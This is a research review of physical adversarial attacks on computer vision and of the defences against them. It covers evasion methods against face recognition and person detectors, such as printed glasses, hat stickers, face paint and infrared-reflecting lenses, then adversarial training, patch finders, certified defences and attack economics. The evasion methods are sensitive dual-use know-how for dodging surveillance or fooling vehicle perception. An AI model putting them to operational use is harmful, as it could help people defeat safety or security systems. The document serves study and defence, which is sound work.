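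This time the researchers first made the face recognition networks harder to fool by adding pictures of people in ordinary patterned glasses to the training data. Three of them then tried the new glasses and glasses made with the 2016 method against four networks. The new glasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames on average, and the older ones in 67%. The 2016 method almost always worked for two of the wearers, but for the third it failed completely against three of the four networks.

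For impersonation, the new method had an average success rate of 68%, compared with 31% for the old one. This comparison is biased towards the new method, because the researchers drew another target at random whenever it failed. They tried 22 targets to get 12 impersonations, one of which worked in only 3% of frames.

The eyeglass frames still worked when the lighting changed, but for two of the networks the odds of success fell by about 6% for every degree the wearer's head turned away from the camera. Of the video frames that fooled one type of network, 44% to 52% also fooled the other type. In the opposite direction, 20% to 28% did.

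An attacker may not need a custom design. In digital tests, the team trained its generators on pictures of 100 people and selected ten pairs of glasses. For more than 90% of the people left out of the training, at least one pair worked. A group could share a small set of designs, though each member would have to find out which pair worked for them. The researchers did not test this with printed glasses.

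### A sticker on a hat

Both glasses experiments used networks that choose among a fixed list of names. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked ArcFace, an open-source model that compares faces by cosine similarity, as a watchlist system might. They put a rectangular colour print on the front of a knitted hat and searched for the pattern that minimises

cos(e_x, e_a) + λ · TV

Here e_x is the list of numbers for a picture of the wearer with the simulated sticker, e_a is the list for an ordinary photograph of the same person, and λ sets the weight of the smoothness penalty. A flat print bends around the forehead, so the researchers simulated the bend as a parabola, tilted the result and pasted it onto the face with small random variations. The finished stickers often looked like raised eyebrows.

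Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore stickers made for them individually. Komkov and Petiushko compared photographs of each person in the hat with and without the sticker, so the hat does not explain the difference. The sticker lowered the similarity score by more than 0.5 in most cases, and to 0.2 or below for nine of the ten people. The researchers gave no success rate because success depends on the similarity threshold the operator sets. They put ArcFace's usual thresholds between 0.328 and 0.823, depending on how many false accepts the operator tolerates. Those nine people would have avoided recognition at any threshold in that range.

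Four of the wearers then repeated the test with different head positions and lighting. The sticker still worked, though less well as they tilted their heads back and less of it faced the camera. It also lowered other models' similarity scores, but by smaller amounts. The attack was white-box and required photographs of each wearer in the hat.

### Makeup and older face finders

If software fails to detect a person's face, that person doesn't need a pattern that fools the recognition model. The artist Adam Harvey used this idea in CV Dazzle, a project he began in 2010. He designed asymmetrical makeup and hairstyles to defeat the Viola-Jones detector, then the standard way to find faces.

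The Viola-Jones face detector slides a window across the picture and tests each position in a series of stages. Each stage adds up the results of simple brightness comparisons, such as whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below it. If the total falls short of the stage's threshold, the detector discards that window at once. This makes it fast, but an attacker only has to make the face fail one stage. Dark paint on the cheeks or a lock of hair across the nose can reverse the contrasts that a stage depends on.

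Sharif and colleagues confirmed the weakness in digital photographs but did not test it on real faces. They altered 20 photographs so that the first stage would miss the face, and 19 escaped detection. When they first added accessories such as a blond wig, glasses or a winter hat, all 20 escaped, and the further changes needed were less than a fifth as large as without them.

Newer detectors such as RetinaFace are neural networks trained on many photographs, including faces in shadow, in profile and partly covered. They combine evidence from the whole face and its surroundings, and don't rule out a face because it fails one early brightness test. Paint that reverses the contrast around the eyes may therefore leave enough evidence elsewhere for them to detect the face. Neural detectors have other weaknesses, but an attacker has to search for them separately, for example by using the detector's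 gradient.

A face that the detector finds may still be hard to recognise. In 2021 Petrelli's team tried 50 improvised disguises on themselves against two recognition models. Masks over the mouth and chin failed, as did most of the makeup, although one geometric design worked. Every successful disguise covered the eyes and the bridge of the nose. The researchers suggest that makeup may emphasise a person's features instead of hiding them.

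Face paint designed by computer can do better. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) searched only stripes and chevrons that a person could paint by hand. They varied only the width, angle and colours, and looked for one pattern that would lower the similarity scores of many faces. In simulation, a chevron pattern optimised against a version of FaceNet cut that model's recognition rate to 0.6%, but a different model still recognised 57.9% of the painted faces. When they limited the colours to a fixed palette, the rates rose to 3.7% and 83.1%.

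They then tested three patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. The simulations had overstated the effect on real faces, but they generally ranked the patterns and models in the right order. The paint worked well against convolutional networks, the older type, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas. Results were mixed against transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of the face.

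### Infrared lights and reflecting lenses

Some methods change the light that reaches the camera instead of exploiting a particular model. Silicon camera sensors respond to wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, while human vision fades out at 700 to 780. A lamp that emits light between those limits can dazzle a camera while looking dark to a passer-by.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of infrared light against face recognition to a visor on which Yamada's team mounted near-infrared LEDs, whose glare hid facial features. A later design put LEDs on a hat and adjusted the position, size and brightness of the spots of light to disrupt the search for facial landmarks. The hat could be used to impersonate someone else as well as to avoid recognition, but the survey considers infrared better suited to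 avoiding recognition, because a few spots of light can hide a feature more easily than they can imitate someone else's.

The main obstacle to infrared attacks is the cheap glass filter that makers of colour cameras commonly put in front of the sensor. It blocks infrared light, including light from the attacker's lamps, because infrared distorts the colours in a photograph. Many security cameras move the filter aside at night and light the scene with their own infrared lamps, which makes them more vulnerable. Petrelli's team built infrared glasses that failed in daylight with one of their two cameras. Brighter lamps need larger batteries and may harm the wearer's eyes.

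Lenses that reflect infrared light need no battery. Zenni Optical, an online glasses retailer, sells a lens coating called ID Guard, which has a faint pink sheen and reflects near-infrared light. Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025) reported its launch in July 2025. Doud (2025) writes on the website Techlicious that Zenni originally developed the coating to make glasses more comfortable outdoors.

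A journalist tried the glasses for 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*. They stopped Face ID from unlocking an iPhone and made the wearer's eyes look black in infrared photographs. But 404 Media warned that an ordinary daylight photograph of the wearer would probably still produce a match in a face database.

Face ID shines infrared light on the face and measures what comes back. Zenni's lens coating reflects 80.44% of light between 700 and 1,100 nanometres, according to the company's support page, as reported in SF Bay View's *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking*. At most 19.56% passes through the lens to the eye. The light crosses the lens again on its way back, so the phone receives no more than 0.1956 × 0.1956, or about 4%, of what it would get from an uncovered eye. Most of the light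 that the coating reflects bounces off at an angle, as from a mirror, and misses the sensor.

An ordinary camera in daylight records visible light, which the lenses must let through for the wearer to see. The camera's filter removes infrared before it reaches the sensor, so the coating has almost no effect on the picture, and the eyes and the rest of the face remain visible. Doud's statement that most face recognition uses infrared is misleading, because systems that search photographs from the web or from ordinary street cameras generally work with visible light.

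404 Media thus demonstrated the coating's effect on a one-to-one check, which the wearer usually wants to pass. The coating is more likely to protect someone from a night camera with infrared lamps. However, recognition may still work even if the eyes look black in a photograph, and Zenni does not guarantee anonymity.

### Newer models and unfamiliar systems

A disguise that works today may fail after a software update. Petrelli and colleagues tested this by filming 39 people as they walked towards a camera at a simulated entry gate. The database held one passport-style photograph of each person. The participants wore several disguises in turn, including snoods, tubes of thin printed fabric pulled up over the face. The researchers ran the videos through models available in late 2022 and again through newer ones in January 2024. They then enlarged the database to 3,000 faces for one of the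 newer models.

The table shows how often the software correctly named the 22 white participants. The first two columns give the best result from any tested configuration for each disguise. This overstates the software's accuracy, because a real operator would have to choose one configuration. The last two columns use a single configuration.

| Disguise | Older models, 39 faces | Newer models, 39 faces | One newer model, 39 faces | Same model, 3,000 faces |
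|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Hat that lights up the face | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

The newer models recognised far more people through the snoods and goggles, although nobody had designed them to defeat these disguises. Much of the gain disappeared with the larger database. A few visible features may be enough to distinguish one person from 38 others but not from thousands, so a test with a small database can make a disguise look weaker than it would be against a long watchlist. The illuminated hat worked less well on black participants. The older models recognised 75% of them, though there were only eight. The researchers think that strong light washes out features on pale skin and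 brings them out on dark skin.

Camera position affected recognition even when people wore no disguise. In an earlier trial with 14 people, two models recognised every undisguised person at the gate but did much worse with cameras mounted high in a hall and above a corridor door. Surveillance cameras often hang in such places, so a person may need less disguise to evade them than to evade a camera at eye level.

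All of these models were open-source. Wang and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on physical attacks on face recognition and cited only four that tested complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. Most researchers photographed people in a laboratory and passed the pictures to a model. Wang and colleagues rate the transferability of accessories such as glasses as low to medium. They rate makeup as more transferable but less robust, partly because a person has to reproduce the design by hand.

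*Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity in images, likewise treats transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central problem. It adds that flat accessories do poorly against anti-spoofing checks, which test whether the camera is facing a live person rather than a photograph or mask. Attackers have responded with textured 3D-printed meshes worn on the face. The survey reports that these meshes evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two phone systems and two access control systems in physical tests. The meshes must fit the wearer's face closely, which makes them more practical for one planned impersonation than for daily privacy.

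Recent work has tried to make these attacks effective against commercial systems. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch for black-box dodging, tested on volunteers in a controlled setting. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) replaces the print with a phone screen, which avoids the printer's colour errors. Its system generates a personal pattern from an uploaded photograph. In tests on commercial services and a real camera, it dodged recognition better than earlier methods. The user has to hold the phone up to the camera, which a guard would probably notice.

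*Ghost Attack* (October 2026) adapted Pepper's ghost, a theatre trick in which a transparent sheet reflects an image that seems to float on the stage. The reflection adds another person's features to the attacker's face before the light reaches the camera. The device was built from consumer electronics and had a high success rate against five open-source recognition models. It also got past software designed to detect spoofed and blended faces. Because the apparatus has to stand between the face and the camera, it is much more practical at an unattended identity check than while walking down a street.

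## How defences work and what they cost

A defender can change how the model learns, clean up the image before the model receives it, run the model on several altered copies of the image, or compare the model's output with other evidence. All four work against some attacks, but much less well against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### Training on attacked images

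Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on a set of pictures. Adversarial training attacks the pictures first, and looks for the weights that achieve

min_θ E { max_δ L( f_θ(x + M·δ), y ) }

For a picture x with correct output y, the inner part of the formula finds the perturbation δ that maximises the loss L within a limit on the perturbation's strength. The mask M confines δ to a patch, as in the stop-sign attack RP2. The outer part adjusts the weights θ of the model f to minimise the average (E) of this worst loss over all the pictures. In practice, the program alternates between strengthening the attack a little and improving the model a little.

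Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean pictures because it minimises the loss under the worst patch. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on clean pictures and 3.0 under the worst patch, while another has 0.3 and 0.9. Adversarial training would select the second set, even though ordinary training would select the first for its lower loss on clean pictures.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to object detectors. Its training program puts a patch on about half the objects in each training picture. The patch's position on the object is random, because the detector could otherwise learn to use it as a clue to where the object is. The program divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change does the most damage. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255.

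The table gives the average precision of Faster R-CNN in finding people. The attacker had full access to the model under test each time.

| Test | Ordinary training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no attack | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Photographs, patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| Simulated person, no attack | 86.4% | 92.5% |
| Simulated person, outfit with a repeating pattern | 0.2% | 60.2% |
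| Simulated person, camouflage-style outfit | 0.3% | 56.4% |

The faint noise was essential. A detector trained with square patches alone scored 35.4% against the patch but under 2% against the outfits, about the same as a detector with no defence. Larger training patches didn't solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that a patch covering most of an object leaves the model too little to learn from.

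Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics processors. Earlier methods for classifiers would have needed separate calculations for every object in a picture, but PBCAT computes the gradients for both the attack and the weights in the same pass through the network. The finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary one. But the method must start from a network that has already had adversarial training, and Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors because nobody had published a suitable starting network for them. A defender also needs a supply of patches, and *IPG* (Lee and Na, 2025) reports generating them up to 11.1 times more efficiently than existing methods.

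Patches computed for an undefended detector lose most of their effect on one trained in this way. One such patch cut the ordinary Faster R-CNN's score to 31.7% but left the PBCAT version at 90.9%. An attacker who can obtain the trained model does better by computing a new patch against it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which the defender trains on the new patches and the attacker computes another set. If the defender adds too many patches to each round of training, the detector may treat the patch as part of the object and report objects that aren't there.

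The protection also varies between detectors. With PBCAT, the FCOS detector scored only 26.0% against the camouflage outfit, and DN-DETR scored 16.8% against the repeating pattern. Zhang and colleagues' real clothes, described earlier, defeated an adversarially trained detector once the designers had included that detector in their search.

Adversarial training changes only the model's weights, so the same detector would respond to a patterned shirt the same way in a car as in a street camera. Li and colleagues trained their detector on 80 kinds of everyday object and mention both autonomous driving and video surveillance as uses.

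### Finding the patch and removing it

Software can also look for the patch, cover it or fill it in, and pass the repaired picture to an unchanged detector. Some programs look for areas with unusually abrupt changes of colour. Others are networks trained on examples of patches, or generative models that have learned what ordinary pictures look like and pick out regions that don't fit.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. The table shows five of the nine methods in this test. The scores are average precision in finding people who carry a patch, and the lowest score is for the worst case.

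| Defence | Average score | Lowest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 32,100 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 459 ms |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 3,419 ms |

A camera that records 25 frames a second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each one, so even SAC would fall slightly behind on the hardware in this test. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes a lighter method meant for small embedded computers and reports tests on person detection.

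NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at outlining them, did best at restoring the detector's ability to find the person, the result that matters to an operator. NutNet did not help every detector, though. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, scoring 65.14%, and adding NutNet lowered its score slightly to 63.66%.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera, which is where patches tend to work best. The defences did better in brighter light.

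### New patches and noisy pictures

A patch detector trained on examples may recognise only the patches it has seen. Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *The Unseen Adversaries* with ten patches and three kinds of random noise, which imitate the grain and stray bright or dark pixels of a poor camera image. In each detector, a network turned a picture into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier used them to decide only whether the picture contained a patch. The classifier was trained on clean pictures and pictures with one kind of patch.

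When training and testing used the same patch, the best combination was right about 99% of the time. With the other nine patches, the best average was 79.9% on one set of photographs and 76.9% on another. Noise lowered these figures by a further 5 to 6 percentage points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that high scores on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security". Adding random noise to the training pictures did not improve the results.

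Noise also made the patches more damaging to undefended models. ResNet-50, a common classifier, labelled 82.70% of clean pictures correctly, 60.85% with a patch, and 12.49% with a patch and the most harmful noise. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the figures were 85.10%, 82.68% and 62.84%. Noise alone presumably caused part of the drop, but the comparison has no separate figure for it. The attack success rate against ResNet-50 rose from 7.04% to 30.34%, which suggests that the noise strengthened the patch as well. A defence tested only on sharp pictures may therefore work less well on a rainy night than the tests suggest.

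### Why a small error rate produces many alarms

Almost every frame from a real camera is harmless, so a patch finder has far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one. If it is wrong on 0.1% of harmless frames, a million of them produce

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms

One camera at 25 frames a second records a million frames in about 11 hours. Suppose someone with a patch appears in another 100 frames during that time, and the patch finder catches every one. The operator then has 1,100 alarms, of which 100, or about 9%, are genuine.

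The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the patch finder's alarm threshold, but the finder will then miss more patches. *SpaNN* (2025) therefore compares patch finders by plotting the share of attacks they catch against the share of harmless images they flag, at many thresholds. A single accuracy figure, like those of Kumar and Agarwal, combines the two kinds of error, so an operator can't tell from it how many alarms to expect.

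Requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames helps if the errors are random, but much less if a bright poster on a wall causes them, because the poster is there in every frame.

Some systems raise no alarm and mask any part of the image they flag as a possible attack. If the flag is wrong, the mask may hide a pedestrian.

### Patches designed to escape the finder

An attacker with a copy of the patch finder can use it to search for a pattern that fools both the detector and the finder. Li and colleagues ran such adaptive attacks on ten defences that don't rely on adversarial training. On pictures without an attack, NAPGuard left Faster R-CNN's score almost unchanged, at 96.1%. Against an adaptive patch, the score was 47.0%, compared with 37.3% without a defence. Jedi scored highest of the ten, at 64.4%.

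Against the full outfits, none of the ten scored above 6%. A patterned outfit has no obvious border between patch and clothing. Even if the software found and covered the pattern, it would also cover most of the wearer.

Attackers can also design patterns without the irregularities that pattern-finding defences look for. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on street infrastructure, reports that some earlier patterns had abrupt seams between tiles and set off an anomaly detector in over 350 frames. Its own pattern is continuous. More natural-looking designs also tended to escape notice, though the attack was often somewhat weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past much of the protection, but that defences with complex or partly random models resisted them relatively well.

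A patch finder processes the image before the detector receives it, so it would treat a patch on a pedestrian the same way in a car as in a street camera. A car has to react at once, which rules out PAD's 32 seconds per image, but the operator of a street camera could run PAD later on a short stretch of stored video.

### Proving that a patch cannot change the answer

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against any patch up to a given size, whatever its pattern or position. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) provides one by hiding parts of the picture and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

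If a picture is divided into a 6 × 6 grid and an attacker can alter any one 2 × 2 block of squares, the block has 25 possible positions. Nine 3 × 3 masks are enough to cover them all, one for each combination of rows 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6 with columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6. A block in columns 1–2 or 2–3 lies inside columns 1–3, one in columns 3–4 or 4–5 lies inside columns 3–5, and one in columns 5–6 lies inside columns 4–6. The same is true of the rows, so at least one mask always hides the whole block.

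The defender runs the classifier on nine copies of the picture, each with a different mask. Suppose it labels all nine "stop". If the picture contains a 2 × 2 patch, one of the masks hides it completely, and that copy is identical to the original, unaltered picture under the same mask. The attacker therefore can't have influenced that copy's label. If the classifier reads the original correctly under all nine masks, "stop" must be the right answer. The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is, or whether there is one. If the classifier misreads the original under some of the masks, the agreed label can be wrong. For example, the original might have produced eight labels of "yield" and one of "stop", and a patch could have changed the eight to "stop".

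Now suppose a patch on a stop sign covers rows 2–3 and columns 3–4, and makes the classifier report a speed limit. Only the mask over rows 1–3 and columns 3–5 hides it completely, so the nine answers might be:

| Mask covers | Columns 1–3 | Columns 3–5 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | speed limit | stop | speed limit |
| Rows 3–5 | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |
| Rows 4–6 | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |

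A majority vote would give the attacker's answer, so PatchCleanser checks each copy that disagrees with the majority. It leaves that copy's mask in place and adds each of the nine masks in turn as a second one. In this example, the first mask hides the patch. If the classifier can still recognise the sign with two parts hidden, all nine new answers are "stop", and the program accepts that label. If any of the new answers differs, the program rejects the label and tries the next dissenting copy. It returns the majority label only if no dissenting label passes.

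Before using the system, the defender can check which pictures this procedure protects. For a clean picture with a known label, the check is to try every pair of masks, including the same mask twice. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser give a wrong label for that picture. There are only three ways it could do so, and the check rules out each of them:

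- All the first answers agree on a wrong label. This is impossible, because one mask hides the patch and restores the right label.
- A wrong dissenting label passes the second round. This is impossible, because one of the second masks hides the patch and produces the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- The program falls back on a wrong majority. In that case the right label was among the dissenters, and with the patch hidden it would have passed the second round, so the program would already have returned it.

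If the patch is p squares wide and neighbouring masks start s squares apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 squares wide, which in the example is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 32 × 32, about 2% of the area, the usual setting has 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Checking one picture then means classifying 666 differently masked copies.

### What certified defences achieve

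PatchCleanser (2021) lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 84.8% to 83.9%, and certified 62.1% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the area. It took 672 milliseconds per picture. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered the certified share to 44.3%. *PatchCURE* (2023) addresses this trade-off between accuracy, speed and the strength of the guarantee, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to pictures with more than one label.

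PatchCleanser's check needs a clean picture, which an operator doesn't have once the system is running. If a patch has fooled the classifier, PatchCleanser may recover the right label but can't show that the answer is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds more rounds of masking, so it can also certify its answer for some pictures that already contain a patch. The paper compares it with PatchCURE on ImageNet. The last column gives the share of pictures for which the method guarantees both the right label and a certificate after any single patch of that size.

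| Method and patch width | Correct on clean pictures | Certified from the clean picture | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

In an actual attack on 500 pictures with patches 32 pixels wide, the undefended classifier got none right, while PatchCURE got 62.2% right and MRCert 49.0%. MRCert's extra guarantee therefore came with more wrong answers. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each.

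Another option is to guarantee only a warning when a patch changes the classifier's answer. A basic guarantee of this kind needs only one round of masks. If every masked copy of the clean picture gets the right label, any patch that changes the answer must also cause a disagreement, which triggers the warning. HiCert, a method described in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also takes account of how confident the classifier is in each answer, and can certify many pictures on which the masked copies disagree. Leading earlier methods failed to certify about one ImageNet picture in four. An attacker can still trigger warnings on purpose, so that the system keeps refusing to answer.

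Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* better figures than PatchCleanser's from a single round of masks, with 84.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 75.5% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Their masks hide every possible patch exactly six times. If the masked copies get different labels, the program returns a label that occurs exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. This rule seems to leave a gap, because if a seventh copy also gets the right label, there may be no label that occurs exactly six times, and the program can then return the attacker's label as the majority. It is therefore unclear whether the 75.5% is as strong a guarantee as PatchCleanser's.

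### How an attacker gets round a certificate

Knowing how PatchCleanser works doesn't help an attacker who stays within its assumptions, because the proof covers every possible pattern. The attacker has to break the assumptions, for example with a larger patch or several patches. PatchCleanser can allow for two patches by using pairs of masks, but in a smaller test it certified only 45.8% of ImageNet pictures against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. In Zhou and colleagues' *MRCert* experiments, neither PatchCURE nor another recent method could certify a single picture against two patches of 48 × 48 pixels or more.

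Distance also matters, because a sticker that fills 1% of the frame from 10 metres fills about 4% from 5 metres. A guarantee for patches of up to 2% of the frame would stop applying as a car drove up to the sticker, or as someone wearing it walked towards a street camera. Full outfits are a more basic problem, because a mask large enough to hide the outfit also hides the wearer. Li and colleagues add that certified methods for detectors are slow and work only against very small perturbations.

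The proof applies equally to pictures from a car and from a street camera. Zhou and colleagues' paper on HiCert gives road signs and face recognition at checkpoints as examples. The response to a warning differs, since a guard at a checkpoint can look at the person, while a driverless car has no driver to check the sign.

### Comparing frames, cameras and sensors

A patch that fools one model in one frame may produce inconsistencies across frames, cameras or models. For instance, a pedestrian might vanish for a tenth of a second, or appear in one camera's view but not in an overlapping one. *AD²* (2026) trains a network to detect such inconsistencies, using three car cameras with overlapping views and two successive moments. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of a detector and a segmentation model for the same picture. Driving systems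 commonly use both kinds of model, and the comparison may add little computation where both already run, but other systems would have to run a second model.

A robot can check its camera against sensors in its own body. If the sensors show the arm on the left, the camera image should show it there too. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) sets the alarm threshold for this check without attacks. The researchers put harmless patches of random noise into training pictures and chose a threshold that flagged fewer than 5% of them. That may suit a laboratory robot, but at that rate a system exposed to a million harmless patches could raise up to 50,000 false alarms.

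Combining frames helps against weak attacks but can make strong ones more effective. Suppose a system takes a majority vote over five frames, and the attack's success in one frame doesn't affect the next. An attack that works in 30% of frames then succeeds only 16% of the time, but one that works in 80% succeeds 94% of the time. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so voting corrects fewer errors than these figures suggest. A system that stores a single correct detection is harder to beat, which may partly explain why so few attacks hid signs from the production cars described earlier.

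An attacker who knows that a defence checks for consistency can search for a pattern whose errors are consistent. *AdvSerial* was tested on a 3D detector that combines successive frames from several cameras. The detector filtered out earlier patterns whose effect varied from frame to frame, but *AdvSerial* suppressed detection in all the views at once. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) exploits the movement of a self-driving car. As the car passes a vehicle painted with the camouflage, the changing angle makes the vehicle's detected position drift smoothly. The tracking software registers the drift as real movement, and the car may brake hard for no reason. *FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on systems that track and follow a target, also searches for patterns whose effects are consistent over space and time, and can bypass several defences that rely on this consistency.

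These checks depend more on where the camera is than the other defences do. A car may have overlapping cameras, motion sensors and sometimes radar or a laser scanner, which measures a pedestrian's shape regardless of what is printed on their shirt. A single street camera can compare only its own frames, but because it doesn't move, software can easily detect something crossing the pavement where the detector finds no person. A network of street cameras with overlapping views could run much the same checks as a car.

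## How likely malicious use is, and whether to publish attacks

Defences cost accuracy, money and time, so a carmaker or police force needs some idea of how often anyone will attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model pays for itself when

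z < p · A

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be right more than 94.05% of the time to do better. Errors that an attacker causes may do far more harm than ordinary ones. If they do r times as much, the robust model can give up at most r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p) in accuracy, where A is the standard model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. For r = 1,000 and one attack per million inputs, that is only about 0.1 percentage points. PatchCleanser gave up 0.9 points on ImageNet, so on these figures it would not be worth using until attacks reached about one input in 100,000, without counting the extra computing it needs.

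The answer therefore depends heavily on p, which Raff and colleagues had to estimate by judgment because they could not measure it. They put it near zero for attackers with full access to a model, who usually have easier ways to do damage, and at low to medium for attackers with less access.

### Easier ways to cause the same harm

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask whether a determined attacker would bother with a perturbation. Their main example is knocking over a stop sign, which works in any light and from any angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. The table compares the attacker's options, with the sticker results taken from the road tests described earlier.

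| Method | What it takes | Effect on the car | What other people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag the sign or knock it over | A few minutes, no expertise | The camera has no sign to read | A missing sign, which someone may report |
| Cover it with a picture of another sign | A large print, no expertise | The car correctly reads the wrong sign | The wrong sign |
| Add computed stickers | A cheap print and some expertise | Uncertain: 28 of 30 combinations failed on production cars | A stop sign with apparent graffiti |

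The cruder methods require less skill and are more likely to succeed. Stickers are more deniable and may last longer, because human drivers still stop at the sign and nobody has much reason to replace it. They affect only automated cars, which might suit someone who wants to discredit one manufacturer but offers little to someone who just wants a crash. A car that checks its camera against a map of known signs could resist all three methods. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) recommended such a check when the first stop-sign stickers appeared.

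An attacker has even less reason to use a perturbation on a number plate. If a traffic camera's software misreads the plate, a person may still read it correctly from the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a driver who wants to avoid a ticket would do better to hide the plate from people as well.

Their argument is weaker for faces. Where a guard compares each visitor with a photograph, an impostor needs a disguise that fools the guard, and printed glasses are not enough. But a venue may rely on cameras to spot banned visitors while its guards, who don't know all the banned faces, look only for covered faces and odd behaviour. These guards would be suspicious of a mask but might ignore ordinary-looking glasses. Gilmer and colleagues consider this kind of attack realistic, and note that a banned group may need to get only one member inside.

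The researchers mainly criticized work on faint perturbations, and they could not find a convincing case in which an attacker needs an alteration that nobody can see. They found many real attackers who alter images crudely. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and spammers put their advertisements in pictures made to confuse spam filters. In one of their experiments, the researchers drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits. The model had the best defence then known against faint perturbations, but they typically needed only six tries to cause an error, with no access to the model's internals.

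Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, added a partial dissent. He argued that, for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. A computed patch could meet all three conditions even if someone can also defeat the same sign by putting a bag over it.

### What attackers do to systems in use

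In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence in working systems. A security company gave them data from its detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

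Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, the usual way to measure how difficult an attack is, therefore leaves out the time people spend. The researchers found 88 papers on attacks or defences of this kind at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

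Phishing is an imperfect guide to adversarial stickers and shirts. A phisher can send thousands of variants almost for free and see which ones get through. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign gets few attempts and may never learn how a passing car responded, so careful preparation on a substitute model is more attractive. Someone can also use a pattern without having computed it, for example by buying an adversarial hoodie.

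Attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep the ones that work. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack on face recognition that uses only printed photographs of faces under specially chosen lighting. The researchers wanted an attack that was easy to launch, and suspected that industry worries less than academics do about whether a perturbation is visible. Deployers still have to plan for simple physical attacks, even if real attackers never compute a gradient.

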